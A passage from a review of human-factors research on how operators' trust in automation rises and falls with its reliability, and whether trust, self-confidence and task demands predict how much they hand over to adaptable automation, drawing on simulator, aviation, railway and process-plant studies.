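A wrong recommendation lowered trust two to four times as much as a correct one raised it. The drop was larger when the error led participants to abandon a correct answer than when they ignored the aid and kept their answer, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the participant's own answer had been wrong.

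The size of the steps did not depend significantly on the aid's overall reliability. A less reliable aid produced more downward steps, and Yang and colleagues think their accumulation explains the lower trust at the end. Based on a rough average of the figures in the table, it took nearly three successes to make up for one failure, so an aid that was right about three times in four would have left trust roughly where it began. Trust after the last trial was 1.3 points higher for each extra percentage point of reliability, and about half a point higher for each extra point on a scale of general propensity to trust machines.

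Lee and See report that small faults with unpredictable effects have reduced trust more than large, constant ones, because operators can learn to work around a constant fault. A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

Early failures seem to damage trust most. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect machines to be perfect and therefore overweight errors. Lee and See cite evidence that trust holds up better when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and improves. Reliable performance, by contrast, soon stops raising trust much. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, people worked with a robot on a series of batteries. Trust in a consistently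 reliable robot rose significantly only between the first battery and the second, while trust in an unreliable one kept falling from one battery to the next in most cases.

With adaptable automation, the operator's choices affect what she learns about the system. A driver who ignores a collision warning can still judge its accuracy, but if she switches lane keeping off after a scare, she no longer sees how well it steers, and her trust has no way to recover. Lee and See suggest that this may be why trust did not fully return in Lee and Moray's plant when the automation improved. A small difference in initial trust could also grow this way. An operator who starts with slightly more trust than another may switch the automation on, see it work and come to trust it more, while the other stays with manual control and doesn't learn how well the automation works.

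### A model of trust as a running total

Guo and Yang put much of this into a simple formula. Their model keeps two totals, α for good experience and β for bad, and predicts trust on a scale from 0 to 1 as the good share of the whole:

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

The model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the range from 0 to 1, and the formula gives its average. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. If the amount for a failure is larger, failures usually change trust more than successes do.

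Suppose an operator starts with 8 units of good experience and 2 of bad, and a failure counts three times as much as a success. These weights are illustrative, since Guo and Yang estimate a separate set for each person.

| | Good (α) | Bad (β) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After one failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| After 12 successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| After a second failure | 20 | 8 | 0.71 |

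One failure lowers trust by 0.18, and the operator needs 12 successes to get back to 0.80. The second failure lowers it by only 0.09, because it comes on top of more experience. As the totals grow, each new event matters less and trust settles at a level that depends on the system's reliability, r:

long-run trust = (r × success weight) ÷ [r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight]

With the weights above, trust in a system that is right 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.75. It would settle at 0.90 only if successes and failures had equal weight.

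Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones that looked for threats. Its predictions of trust were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, a smaller error than that of earlier models. People varied a good deal, and Guo and Yang sorted them into Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers.

The model leaves out some of what Yang and colleagues observed, such as trust falling more when an error leads to a bad outcome. It also predicts the same final trust whether the failures came early or late, because it only adds up successes and failures.

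### When reliability rises or falls

An experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada shows how far real ratings can depart from such a model. Ninety-eight people judged whether blue or orange squares were more common in each of 300 images, where one colour outnumbered the other by 51 to 49. Before each image appeared for 1.2 seconds, an automated aid recommended an answer. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent, in steps of 10 points every 50 trials. For the other, it fell from 100 to 50 per cent. Both groups therefore received about 225 correct recommendations and 75 wrong ones. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

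In the group with the declining aid, trust held up for a while and then fell. Surprisingly, trust also fell steadily in the group whose aid was improving. With the illustrative weights used above, the running-total model predicts a steep drop to about 0.30 in the first 50 trials for this group, then a climb to about 0.51. The participants' answers became more accurate as the aid improved, so they were presumably still using it.

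One explanation is that an aid with 50 per cent reliability on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss, and people who start with such an aid may dismiss it permanently. A second experiment gave this some support. Its 49 participants started with an aid that was 70 per cent reliable, and their trust rose over the first 200 trials as the aid improved, then levelled off. Another explanation is that participants could not tell how good the aid was, because the images were hard to judge and nobody told them which answers were right. This second explanation fits better with the finding that, in the first 50 trials, people with the 70 per cent aid trusted it less than the earlier group had trusted the 50 per cent aid.

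Two follow-ups used the same colour task. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people for their own answer before showing them the aid's. This time trust stayed flat in both groups. How often people switched to the aid's answer changed with its reliability, rising in one group and falling in the other, though neither trend was significant by itself. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then told participants the correct answer after every trial. Trust still did not follow the changes in reliability, but people who had started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout.

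In experiments using the same task, trust has therefore fallen, stayed level, or stayed level with a gap between the groups. These experiments were brief, online, and offered small rewards, so no single one is enough to support a general law. But they cast doubt on the idea that trust simply follows reliability, even over a few hundred trials and with the right answer shown on the screen.

### Takeovers and malfunctions in a simulated car

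Trust followed a clearer pattern in a driving simulator study at Ulm University in Germany, where nobody could miss a failure. Thirty-one participants travelled along a motorway in a car that steered and overtook by itself while they played Tetris on a tablet. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. For 16 participants, the car malfunctioned halfway through. It sounded a signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

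Those 16 drivers' average trust was 5.69 before the malfunction, 5.06 just after it and 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. Among the 15 drivers who had no malfunction, trust rose from 4.88 at the start to 5.72, and by the last manoeuvre the two groups did not differ significantly. Trust therefore recovered after one uneventful manoeuvre, compared with 12 successes in the worked example. However, the malfunction was harmless and the car handled it safely, which may have reassured drivers as much as it alarmed them.

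Trust also dipped when the car reached a design limit and asked the driver to take over. It recovered after the first request, but fell again after a second near the end of the drive and was still down at the final rating. Drivers seem to have lowered their trust as if these requests were errors, even though the car was doing what its designers intended.

In a second experiment with 47 people, the researchers told half of them beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and let them practise an emergency stop. The warning did not significantly lower their initial trust. Among the unprepared drivers, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 when the malfunction came, then recovered to 5.55. Among the prepared drivers it changed little, from 5.75 to 5.67 and then to 5.83. The benefit is less certain than these figures suggest, because these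 two groups had only 11 and 12 members and the researchers tested for a dip within each group instead of comparing the dips directly.

### Railway signallers and the value of understanding

Laboratory participants are usually novices who have used the automation for an hour. Balfe and colleagues instead studied 21 British railway signallers, each with at least five years' experience of Automatic Route Setting (ARS). This software sets routes for timetabled trains and decides which late train goes first. Signallers can switch it off, but more often they block it on one stretch of track or set a route before it does. A researcher observed them in 90-minute sessions, recording their activity every five seconds. The signallers then rated 19 statements about the system.

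Signallers spent between 1 and 19 per cent of their time intervening. Some of the largest differences were between people at the same workstation, at the same time of day, with almost the same trains. Signallers who intervened little were more likely than those who intervened a lot to agree that they trusted ARS and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups differed most clearly on understanding. They did not differ on statements about the system's competence, and trust had no detectable relation to how much time people spent monitoring.

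Balfe and colleagues contrast this with the laboratory finding that reliability and competence matter most. The two results may be compatible. All the signallers used the same dependable system, so its reliability varied too little to explain differences between them. Laboratory experimenters deliberately vary reliability and give participants little chance to understand the system. The comparison was also based on about 13 people. It covered 19 statements and three kinds of activity, so about three significant differences would be expected by chance, though the researchers found nine.

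It is also unclear whether understanding came first. Signallers who leave the system alone may see more of how it behaves, or may only feel that they understand it. One answer suggests the latter, since those who intervened little were more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions, although it does not show in advance which route it will set.

### The argument for calibrated trust

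If too much trust and too little are both harmful, the obvious aim is to match trust to what the system can do. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) traces this aim, calibrated trust, to human-factors research of the 1980s, and to Muir in particular. The case for it runs as follows:

1. Operators' trust follows the system's reliability, or will do so with good design and training.
2. Operators rely on a system to the extent that they trust it.
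3. Therefore, if their trust matches the system's reliability, they will rely on it as much as they should.

Lee and See say that trust should match the automation's capability on average. It should also have good resolution, so that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and it should change with the situation. For example, a driver with well-calibrated trust would trust lane keeping less when she reached roadworks, even before it made a mistake.

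### Trust when failures are rare

The picture-recognition task gave trust every chance to follow reliability. Failures were frequent, and participants learned the result of each answer at once. Drivers and pilots supervise systems that fail far less often. Imagine two cars, one with automation that fails once in 1,000 hours on average and one with automation that fails once in 10,000. If failures strike at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in t hours is

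e^(−t ÷ average hours between failures)

After 300 hours, a driver has a 74 per cent chance of having seen no failure with the worse system and a 97 per cent chance with the better one. If she began by thinking she was equally likely to have either system, 300 hours without a failure should raise her estimate that she has the better one to only 57 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure, she would need about 3,300 hours without a failure, or nine years at an hour a day. Her trust may be high and steady all that time, but it cannot reflect the tenfold difference in reliability because her own experience does not reveal it.

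The same arithmetic shows that a sharp loss of trust after a failure can be a sound inference. If the driver experienced one failure in those 300 hours, the chance that she had the worse system would rise from 50 to 88 per cent. When failures are rare, a single one carries much more information than a long run of successes.

Better information has to come from outside the driver's own experience. Ten thousand cars driven for 300 hours each would produce about 3,000 failures with the worse system and 300 with the better one, a difference that a manufacturer or regulator could easily see. Knowing how the system works also helps, because a driver who understands that the camera needs painted lines can trust it less when the lines disappear.

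### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

The evidence that operators rely on a system to the extent that they trust it is mixed. In the experiment by Holland and colleagues, people changed how often they took the aid's advice, but their reported trust did not change. They may have been acting on a belief about the aid's accuracy that the trust question did not capture. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, treat the operator's estimate of how likely the automation is to be correct as a key variable, and note that people accept more advice from aids they judge to be more reliable.

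Even if trust followed reliability and reliance followed trust, operators would not always rely on a system appropriately, because relying on it in proportion to its reliability is not always right. Suppose an aid is correct 80 per cent of the time on a two-way choice, and an operator accepts a random 80 per cent of its advice and rejects the rest. She will be right in 68 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but she would be right in 80 per cent if she always followed the aid. If she could get 90 per cent right unaided, she would do better to ignore it. She needs to know when the aid is wrong. In their review of 22 experiments on advice from AI systems, Raees and Papangelis adopt a similar definition of appropriate reliance, as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They argue that trust scores do not measure this ability.

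It is also hard to say what it would mean for trust to match reliability. A trust rating of 80 on a slider is not a claim that the system is right 80 per cent of the time, so a gap between the rating and the system's reliability may mean nothing. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system built to detect and correct such gaps during use by estimating the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness separately and comparing them. Every recorded session began with a verdict of too little trust, before the user and the system had exchanged any messages, purely because of how the two scores had been set up. The paper suggests comparing the evidence behind the scores rather than the scores.

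Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to calibrated trust as a general goal for decisions made with AI. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. It correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter from the storm, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker's trust in the tool's answer was justified, but the length of the path was the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes sense only when someone can establish whether the machine's output was correct, the standard for judging it stays the same, and the goals and options are known in advance.

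They accept that it is useful for well-defined problems, and much of the automation that operators supervise handles such problems. Anyone can check afterwards whether a car stayed in its lane or a tank stayed within its temperature limits. The objection is stronger for the decisions around the automation, such as whether to set out in a storm at all. A driver could trust her lane-keeping system exactly as much as its reliability warrants and still make that decision badly.

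## Reliance: how much operators hand over, and why

Reliance is how much operators use a system, which can differ from how much they trust it. One driver may trust her lane-keeping system but steer by hand because she thinks she does it better, while another doubts the same system but leaves it on because he is tired. Both can turn the system on or off at any moment, so one would expect people to hand over less to a system that makes more mistakes.

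O'Hara and Higgins describe the standard version of this expectation in *Adaptive automation*, a 2020 review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (not the driving paper of the same name). In their model, as reliability falls, operators give more attention to monitoring the automation and their performance gets worse. Eventually they switch to working by hand, and performance recovers a little. Continuing to use automation that should have been abandoned is called "misuse", and giving up on reliable automation is called "disuse". The model has no figure for the reliability at which operators give up. Several experiments in which operators could choose the level of automation have found no sign of such a point, even when the system was wrong quite often.

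### Trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray's participants, who ran the simulated pasteurisation plant, rated their trust lower after each pump fault. But Lee and Moray concluded that trust explained only part of the choice between manual and automatic control. The other part was self-confidence, the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task by hand. Their rule is that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and work by hand when it does not. What matters is therefore a margin:

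margin = trust in the automation − self-confidence in manual control

The following ratings, out of 100, are invented to show how the rule works.

| Situation | Trust | Self-confidence | Margin | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable automation | 80 | 60 | +20 | Automatic |
| Less reliable, trust falls a little | 65 | 60 | +5 | Automatic |
| Less reliable, trust falls a lot | 55 | 60 | −5 | Manual |
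| Less reliable, trust and self-confidence both fall | 55 | 40 | +15 | Automatic |

The operator's trust falls in each of the last three rows, but she changes her behaviour in only one. After a modest loss of trust, she may still have more confidence in the automation than in herself, and a larger loss makes no difference if she has also lost confidence in herself.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that Riley reached a similar conclusion in 1995, as did de Vries and colleagues in 2003 with a route-planning task. Wiczorek and Meyer later found that people who trusted an aid less than they trusted themselves still did not do everything by hand, so the rule holds only as a tendency.

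Patton tested it with about 150 undergraduates who ran a simulated warehouse. On one half of the screen, a lorry slowly filled with packages, and participants had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. On the other half, they matched four-letter package codes, which looked quite different in the easy condition and very similar in the difficult one. The automation showed "DISPATCH" in red when a lorry was ready, but participants still had to press the button. In every 15 lorries, it made one miss and one false alarm. After trying each condition with and without the automation, participants chose whether to have it for the next block.

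Between 55 and 60 per cent of participants switched the automation on, with no significant difference between the easy and difficult conditions. Those who never chose it trusted it less than those who chose it once or twice. Overall, participants with higher trust and lower self-confidence tended to use it more, as the rule predicts. However, participants gave their ratings after the block they had chosen, so those who had just used the automation had had more chance to see it work.

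The averages fit the rule less well. Self-confidence averaged about 6.4 out of 10 and trust about 5.4, so under the rule a typical participant would have worked by hand, but participants chose the automation more than half the time. Trust was measured with four questions and self-confidence with one, so a 6 on one scale may not equal a 6 on the other. It seems safer to expect use of the automation to rise as trust increases relative to self-confidence than to expect people to switch exactly when the two scores are equal.

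People can also misjudge their own ability. Participants dispatched 63 per cent of lorries on time in the easy condition and 57 per cent in the difficult one, but their confidence in dispatching them by hand hardly changed. According to Patton, Riley found no correlation between how well people did a task by hand and how much they automated it. De Vries and colleagues found that people who had planned routes badly by hand were no more likely to use the aid. The people who most need help may therefore not ask for it, because they do not know they need it.

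Task difficulty did influence the use of automation when people could perceive it. In Patton's second experiment, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest and the hardest. A third experiment changed how hard the task seemed without changing how hard it was, and participants' use of automation followed the workload they perceived.

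Warehouse participants who had first worked by hand chose the automation more often than those who had started with it. In earlier studies, Moray and colleagues had found that starting by hand made operators more self-confident, which should reduce use, whereas de Vries and colleagues had found that starting by hand widened the margin in favour of automation.

### The Fribourg experiments

In 2016 Chavaillaz, Wastell and Sauer compared groups of operators whose automation differed in reliability, as part of a series of process-control studies connected with the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. Operators could choose among several levels of automation, including none. Patton reports that reliability did not affect which level they chose, and that people tended to pick one level and keep it. Patton also cites three later papers by Chavaillaz, Sauer and colleagues in which reliability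 again did not affect the choice of level, but did affect how complacent operators became.

One of the follow-up experiments also tested whether people carry their expectations from one system to another. Forty participants trained for three hours on a process-control simulation with six levels of automation. The system was 100 per cent reliable during training for some and 50 per cent reliable for the others. They then worked for two and a half hours with a system that was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable.

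Most participants rarely switched between levels of automation. The most popular level relieved them of most tasks but left them the authority to decide. Training on an unreliable system had little effect on how well they later performed or how closely they checked the automation. Participants whose system was only 60 per cent reliable during the test performed worse and had less confidence in themselves.

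The drop in self-confidence matters for Lee and Moray's rule. Moray and colleagues found in 2000 that reliability changed trust but not self-confidence. In that case, an unreliable system should push people towards manual control. But if an unreliable system lowers both trust and self-confidence, as in the last row of the table of invented ratings, the margin between them may not shrink. Operators who get poor results with a faulty system may partly blame themselves, and operators who doubt their own ability have less reason to take over.

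The popular level also helps explain why operators' choice stayed constant. It leaves the final decision to the operator, who can reject a bad proposal while the software continues the routine work. When reliability drops, she might sensibly keep the same level and check the system more closely. The experiment found complacency when the system was highly reliable, which fits the idea that operators adjusted how closely they watched the system rather than how much work they gave it.

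Trust usually does fall when reliability falls, so operators can trust a system less and still hand it the same amount of work. In an early process-control experiment, any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the system's overall performance. This suggests how trust can fall without a change in reliance, since operators have little reason to take over the work when a fault doesn't affect performance.

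### Seventeen Army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied the same question with 17 professional pilots, US Army aviators who had flown almost 2,200 hours on average. They did four trials of about five minutes on the army's version of the MATB, the simulation in which participants do four flying tasks at once. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent in the other two, in random order.

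Pilots could switch on the automation for any task whenever they liked (delegation). If their performance on a task fell below a set threshold, the screen also prompted them to switch it on, and some did (compliance). Pilots answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation before the first trial, and filled in Jian and colleagues' 12-statement trust questionnaire after every trial.

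Pilots used the automation for a similar share of the time at both levels of reliability. Pilots with a higher general propensity to trust reported more trust after the trials, but the questionnaire answers did not predict how long pilots used the automation, whether they delegated or whether they followed prompts.

The type of task mattered far more. With 17 pilots and four trials, each task offered 68 occasions on which a pilot might delegate.

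| Task | Occasions with delegation (of 68) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the fuel tanks at their target level | 59 | 87% |
| Holding the drifting circle in its square | 51 | 75% |
| Tuning the radio | 25 | 37% |
| Responding to the lights | 24 | 35% |

Pilots usually handed over the two tasks that need continuous attention. This choice makes sense because radio calls and lights need only an occasional response.

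Pilots followed prompts about equally often on all four tasks, but more often when they felt busy. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Whether pilots follow a prompt thus seems to depend on how they are coping at that moment, unlike delegation, which seems to depend on the nature of the task.

Delegation was also associated with more time under automation than compliance was, with coefficients of 0.309 and 0.193 in the statistical models. Ranes and colleagues take this as evidence that operators stay with automation for longer when using it was their own idea. The evidence is thin. With standard errors of 0.041 and 0.052, the difference between the two estimates falls just short of conventional statistical significance if they are treated as independent. Timing alone could also produce a difference, because a pilot can delegate in the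 first second of a five-minute trial, but a prompt appears only after performance has slipped, when less time remains.

The main result also calls for caution because pilots may not have noticed when the automation was less reliable. Ranes and colleagues created the two levels of reliability by changing how quickly the automation responded and how tightly it kept to its targets. Pilots may have found sluggish automation harder to notice than automation that plainly failed three times in ten. They do not report whether trust was lower after the 70 per cent trials, which would have shown whether the pilots had noticed. The study is therefore good evidence that stated trust did not predict use, but weaker evidence that pilots knew the automation was worse and used it anyway.

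### How closely trust and use go together

Patton collected 25 published correlations between people's stated trust in automation and how much they used it or followed its advice. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in stated trust accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) is a published version of this review and reaches the same conclusion, that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. It also covers experiments that deliberately varied reliability, in which higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence, the paper's term for use of any kind.

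The individual correlations behind the 0.15 average ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and both extremes come from classic process-control experiments. Lee and Moray found three slightly negative correlations with 18 participants. Muir and Moray found −0.16 in one experiment and 0.71 in another, each with six people. Most of the other correlations concern accepting alerts or advice. The few that concern switching automation on come from groups of 23 people or fewer, so the true relation for adaptable automation could be quite a bit stronger or weaker than 0.15.

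These correlations also compare different people, whereas Lee and Moray's rule is about one person's decisions. If every driver switched lane keeping off whenever her trust dropped by 20 points, trust would fully determine when each driver switched it off. But if one driver's ratings are usually around 90 and another's around 50, comparing the two drivers might show no relation between trust and use. A low correlation across people is therefore a good reason not to infer someone's trust from their use, but trust may still influence what that person does next.

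Trust was more closely related to where people looked. Across three correlations from two studies, people who trusted automation more tended to spend less time monitoring it (average r = −0.31). The correlation is still modest, and the studies had only 35 and 6 participants, but it agrees with the Fribourg result, in which operators' checking changed even though the level of automation did not.

### Why use may not follow reliability

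Ranes and colleagues suggest that pilots found both 70 and 90 per cent reliability good enough. That could be a rational judgement. Suppose a pilot scores 60 per cent on each of four tasks when she does them all, and 80 per cent on each of three when the automation takes the fourth. Handing over that task raises the average across all four from 60 per cent to 77.5 per cent if the automation is 70 per cent reliable, and to 82.5 per cent if it is 90 per cent reliable. She should hand over the task in both cases, so the difference in reliability should not alter her choice.

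The Army data are consistent with this. Pilots' task scores were about one point higher for every extra 10 per cent of the time they used automation. Their workload ratings did not fall, perhaps because they kept watching the automation. Xu, Ma and colleagues tested how people recognise types of vehicle in *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*. They found that an aid with 90 per cent reliability made people faster and reduced their workload, and that one with 70 per cent reliability still supported them. People may even accept a worse result on one task for the sake of others. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that they often rely on flawed aids to save attention for other work.

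Operators performed worse with the Fribourg system at 60 per cent reliability than others did with a perfect system, which makes it harder to call the less reliable system good enough. But an operator has to choose between a poor system and running the plant by hand, and the poor system may still be better, especially if she can overrule it.

Operators could also keep the level constant out of habit and because switching takes effort. Patton suggests that people avoid the mental effort of working out which level is best, and cites a 1995 experiment by Harris and colleagues. Participants with seven hours of training changed level more often than newcomers, partly because switching had become easier for them. The experiment had only ten participants, so it is weak evidence. Patton also cites a finding by Sauer and Chavaillaz that operators who switched more tended to perform worse. Switching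 may have distracted them, or they may have switched because things were already going wrong.

Effort is a less convincing explanation for the Army result, because pilots could turn the automation on or off with a mouse click. The short trials are a bigger concern. Pilots had only five minutes to notice that the automation had become less accurate, while also doing three other tasks. The Fribourg participants had two and a half hours to learn that their system was often wrong.

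Finally, small experiments easily miss real effects. A simple before-and-after comparison of 17 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. That figure is only a rough guide for Ranes and colleagues' study, which took several measurements from each pilot and used a more complex analysis. The Fribourg follow-up, if it had two equal groups of 20, would need a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations for the same chance.

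Small samples can even make reliability appear to affect trust but not use when it affects both. Suppose, for illustration, that lower reliability reduces trust by 0.8 standard deviations and use by 0.4, in line with the rough two-to-one ratio that Patton and Wickens found. An experiment with 20 people in each group would detect the drop in trust about seven times in ten, but the drop in use only about one time in four. If the two measures varied independently, around half of such experiments would detect the drop in trust and miss the drop in use.

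This is probably the strongest reason not to conclude that reliability has no effect on use under adaptable automation. The repeated Fribourg results make a large effect unlikely over the range of reliability those experiments covered, but a moderate one remains possible. De Vries and colleagues found that people chose automation more often when it was more reliable.

### Accepting advice and switching a system on

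The findings seem to contradict research on diagnostic aids, where behaviour clearly responds to reliability. People obey more alarms without checking when a larger share of alarms is true. In Holland and colleagues' colour-judgement task, people used the aid's advice more when it was more reliable, although their trust did not follow its reliability. The accuracy of their final answers also rose and fell with the aid's.

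Patton argues that studies of diagnostic aids and studies of adaptable automation measure different decisions. A diagnostic aid is usually present throughout, and the person decides whether to accept each piece of advice. With adaptable automation, the person decides whether to have the help at all. A driver who turns on her collision warning can still decide whether to brake at each alarm. If the warning becomes unreliable, she can ignore more of its alarms and leave it on, because a warning she can ignore is little trouble to her.

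The number of decisions also differs. Holland and colleagues' participants made 300 judgements, and each time they disagreed with the aid they decided whether to accept its advice. An operator who sets a level at the start and leaves it there makes one decision in two hours. Reliance can shift gradually with reliability when it consists of many small decisions, but not when it depends on a single setting that either changes or stays the same.

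The distinction between switching automation on and accepting its decisions is less clear when the automation acts for itself. A driver can ignore a bad collision warning, but lane keeping that steers badly will move the car unless she intervenes. Reliability should therefore matter more to her choice of level. The popular level in the Fribourg experiments was closer to the collision warning, because operators still made the decision. Those experiments are therefore a poor guide to what people would do if the only alternative to manual control were a system they could not overrule.

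Hoff and Bashir, whose work Patton also reviews, suggest that trust and use should be less closely related when operators cannot tell how much the automation is helping them or have little freedom to choose. An operator handling four tasks at once may have no practical alternative to using it. Her low trust then appears in her ratings, and perhaps in her glances at the automated task, but not in the log of what she switched on.

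### Differences between operators

Most Fribourg operators stuck to one level, apparently out of personal preference, but that level varied widely from one operator to another. Operators also vary in real work, where the railway signallers spent anywhere from 1 to 19 per cent of their time intervening in the same automatic system. Such large differences between people can easily hide an effect of reliability in a small experiment.

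Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, tested whether these preferences depend partly on attentional control, the ability to focus on what matters and shift attention between tasks. They measured it in 303 students with a questionnaire, then asked how much of an imaginary detection task the students would give to a computer that was right 90 per cent of the time. Students with low attentional control wanted the computer to do 67.5 per cent of the work on average, and those with high attentional control 61.5 per cent. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group, where some students wanted almost no help and others nearly full automation.

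The researchers then invited 18 students from each end of the scale to do a real detection task. Lines appeared on a screen and tones sounded in their earphones, and participants had to pick out the ones that lasted a shorter time than the rest. Sometimes they did both tasks at once. They could change freely among four levels:

- The participant identifies everything alone.
- The participant answers first, then sees the machine's answer and may change their own.
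- The participant leads on one side of the screen or one earphone, and the machine leads on the other.
- The machine answers, and the participant has three seconds to veto it.

Again, students with lower attentional control preferred more automation. This could be a sensible way to compensate, since people who find it hard to divide their attention have more to gain from handing some of the work to automation.

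Other operator characteristics have predicted reliance less well. The Army aviators who said they often used automated technology did not use the automation in the experiment any more than the others did. The aviators' general propensity to trust automation also had no detectable effect on how much they used it, although a sample of 17 is too small to rule one out.

Strong personal preferences are a reason to let operators choose the level of automation, because no single level would suit everybody. But people may not know which level suits them. In a further experiment, Thropp and colleagues assigned participants a level instead of letting them pick one, and those participants performed better.

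## Whether performance improves when the operator chooses

Supporters of adaptable automation hope that it will perform nearly as well as full automation without its main drawbacks for operators, which are poor awareness of what the system is doing and slow recovery when it fails. Testing this requires measuring how well the human and machine perform together while the automation works (routine performance) and, separately, after it stops working (failure performance). For example, a lane-keeping system may hold a car steadier for an hour than the driver could, but the driver may then be slow to steer when the road markings vanish. If markings rarely vanish, an average over the whole trip will barely reflect the slow response.

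### The Idaho experiments

Le Blanc and colleagues measured both kinds of performance in their simulated chemical plant at Idaho National Laboratory. They compared manual control, intermediate automation (the machine proposes an action and waits for the operator's consent), adaptable automation and full automation. In the 2014 experiment, 101 psychology students each took part for about an hour. The researchers expected adaptable automation to give the best combination of performance and awareness, but found no difference between it and intermediate automation.

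That result is weak evidence against adaptable automation. The students had little training, the plant needed constant adjustment, and many students lost control of it and never regained it. They also handed over a similar number of actions in the adaptable and intermediate conditions, so the two conditions may have differed little in practice.

The 2015 experiment dealt with most of these problems. Sixteen laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators, took part for about ten hours each. Before the scored runs, they had to control the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. Each then worked in all four conditions on each of four days. The table shows the average number of seconds in a minute when at least one process was out of range, first around a routine change in customer demand and then after a fault.

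| | Minute before a change | Minute during it | Minute after it | Minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

More automation reduced the time out of range around routine changes but increased it after faults. Over the three minutes around a change, full automation cut this time by 19.0 seconds compared with manual control, and adaptable automation cut it by 15.1 seconds, 79 per cent as much. After a fault, full automation added 10.9 seconds and adaptable automation added 6.1 seconds, 56 per cent as much. Intermediate automation produced 42 per cent of full automation's reduction around routine changes and 11 per cent of its increase after faults.

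Le Blanc and colleagues conclude that adaptable automation delivered part of its expected benefit. They had predicted that people would handle faults better with it than with intermediate automation, but people handled them worse. The researchers do not report how much of the plant people automated in the adaptable condition. If most participants automated nearly everything, they may have recovered slowly because of how much they automated, not because they were free to choose.

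Scores on the awareness questions differed little between conditions, because nearly everyone answered correctly. On questions about recent events, participants averaged 5.81 out of 6 in the manual condition, 5.74 in both the intermediate and adaptable conditions, and 5.73 with full automation. But participants rated the adaptable plant as the most stable and least complex, and felt that it left them the most spare mental capacity. They rated workload highest under manual control, followed by intermediate, adaptable and full automation.

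### Working out the break-even

Whether adaptable automation keeps the plant in range for longer than manual control depends on how often faults occur. It gained 15.1 seconds in range per routine change and lost 6.1 seconds per fault, so it does better overall unless there are more than about 2.5 faults for every routine change. The experiment had one fault for every routine change.

The same method can compare all four conditions. If r is the number of faults per routine change, then

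time out of range per change = time around the change + r × time after a fault

With one fault per change, adaptable automation has the lowest total, at 21.3 seconds, compared with 22.2 for full automation, 23.6 for intermediate automation and 30.3 for manual control. At other values of r, other conditions have the lowest total.

| Faults per routine change | Condition with the least time out of range |
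|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.8 | Automatic |
| 0.8 to 1.5 | Adaptable |
| 1.5 to 6.6 | Intermediate |
| More than 6.6 | Manual |

Adaptable automation performs best only in a narrow range of conditions. Most real plants have far fewer faults than routine changes, so by this measure full automation would be best for them.

Average time out of range is a poor guide to safety, however. A tank slightly too warm for six seconds may spoil a little product, whereas a safety shutdown stops the plant. In the minute after a fault, there were about 6 shutdowns per 100 faults under manual control, 6 with intermediate automation, 11 with adaptable automation and 13 with full automation. Shutdowns around routine changes were rare. Out of roughly 127 changes in each condition, there were 9 shutdowns under manual control, 3 with intermediate automation, 4 with adaptable automation and 1 with full automation.

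Counted this way, adaptable automation prevented about 4 shutdowns per 100 changes and added about 5 per 100 faults, so it and manual control perform equally at 0.8 faults per change instead of 2.5. At the experiment's fault rate, adaptable automation was clearly better than manual control when measured in seconds but slightly worse when measured in shutdowns. Intermediate automation had the fewest shutdowns overall. The time measure may have made shutdowns look harmless, because the simulator returned every process to normal after each one, which would have stopped the timing.

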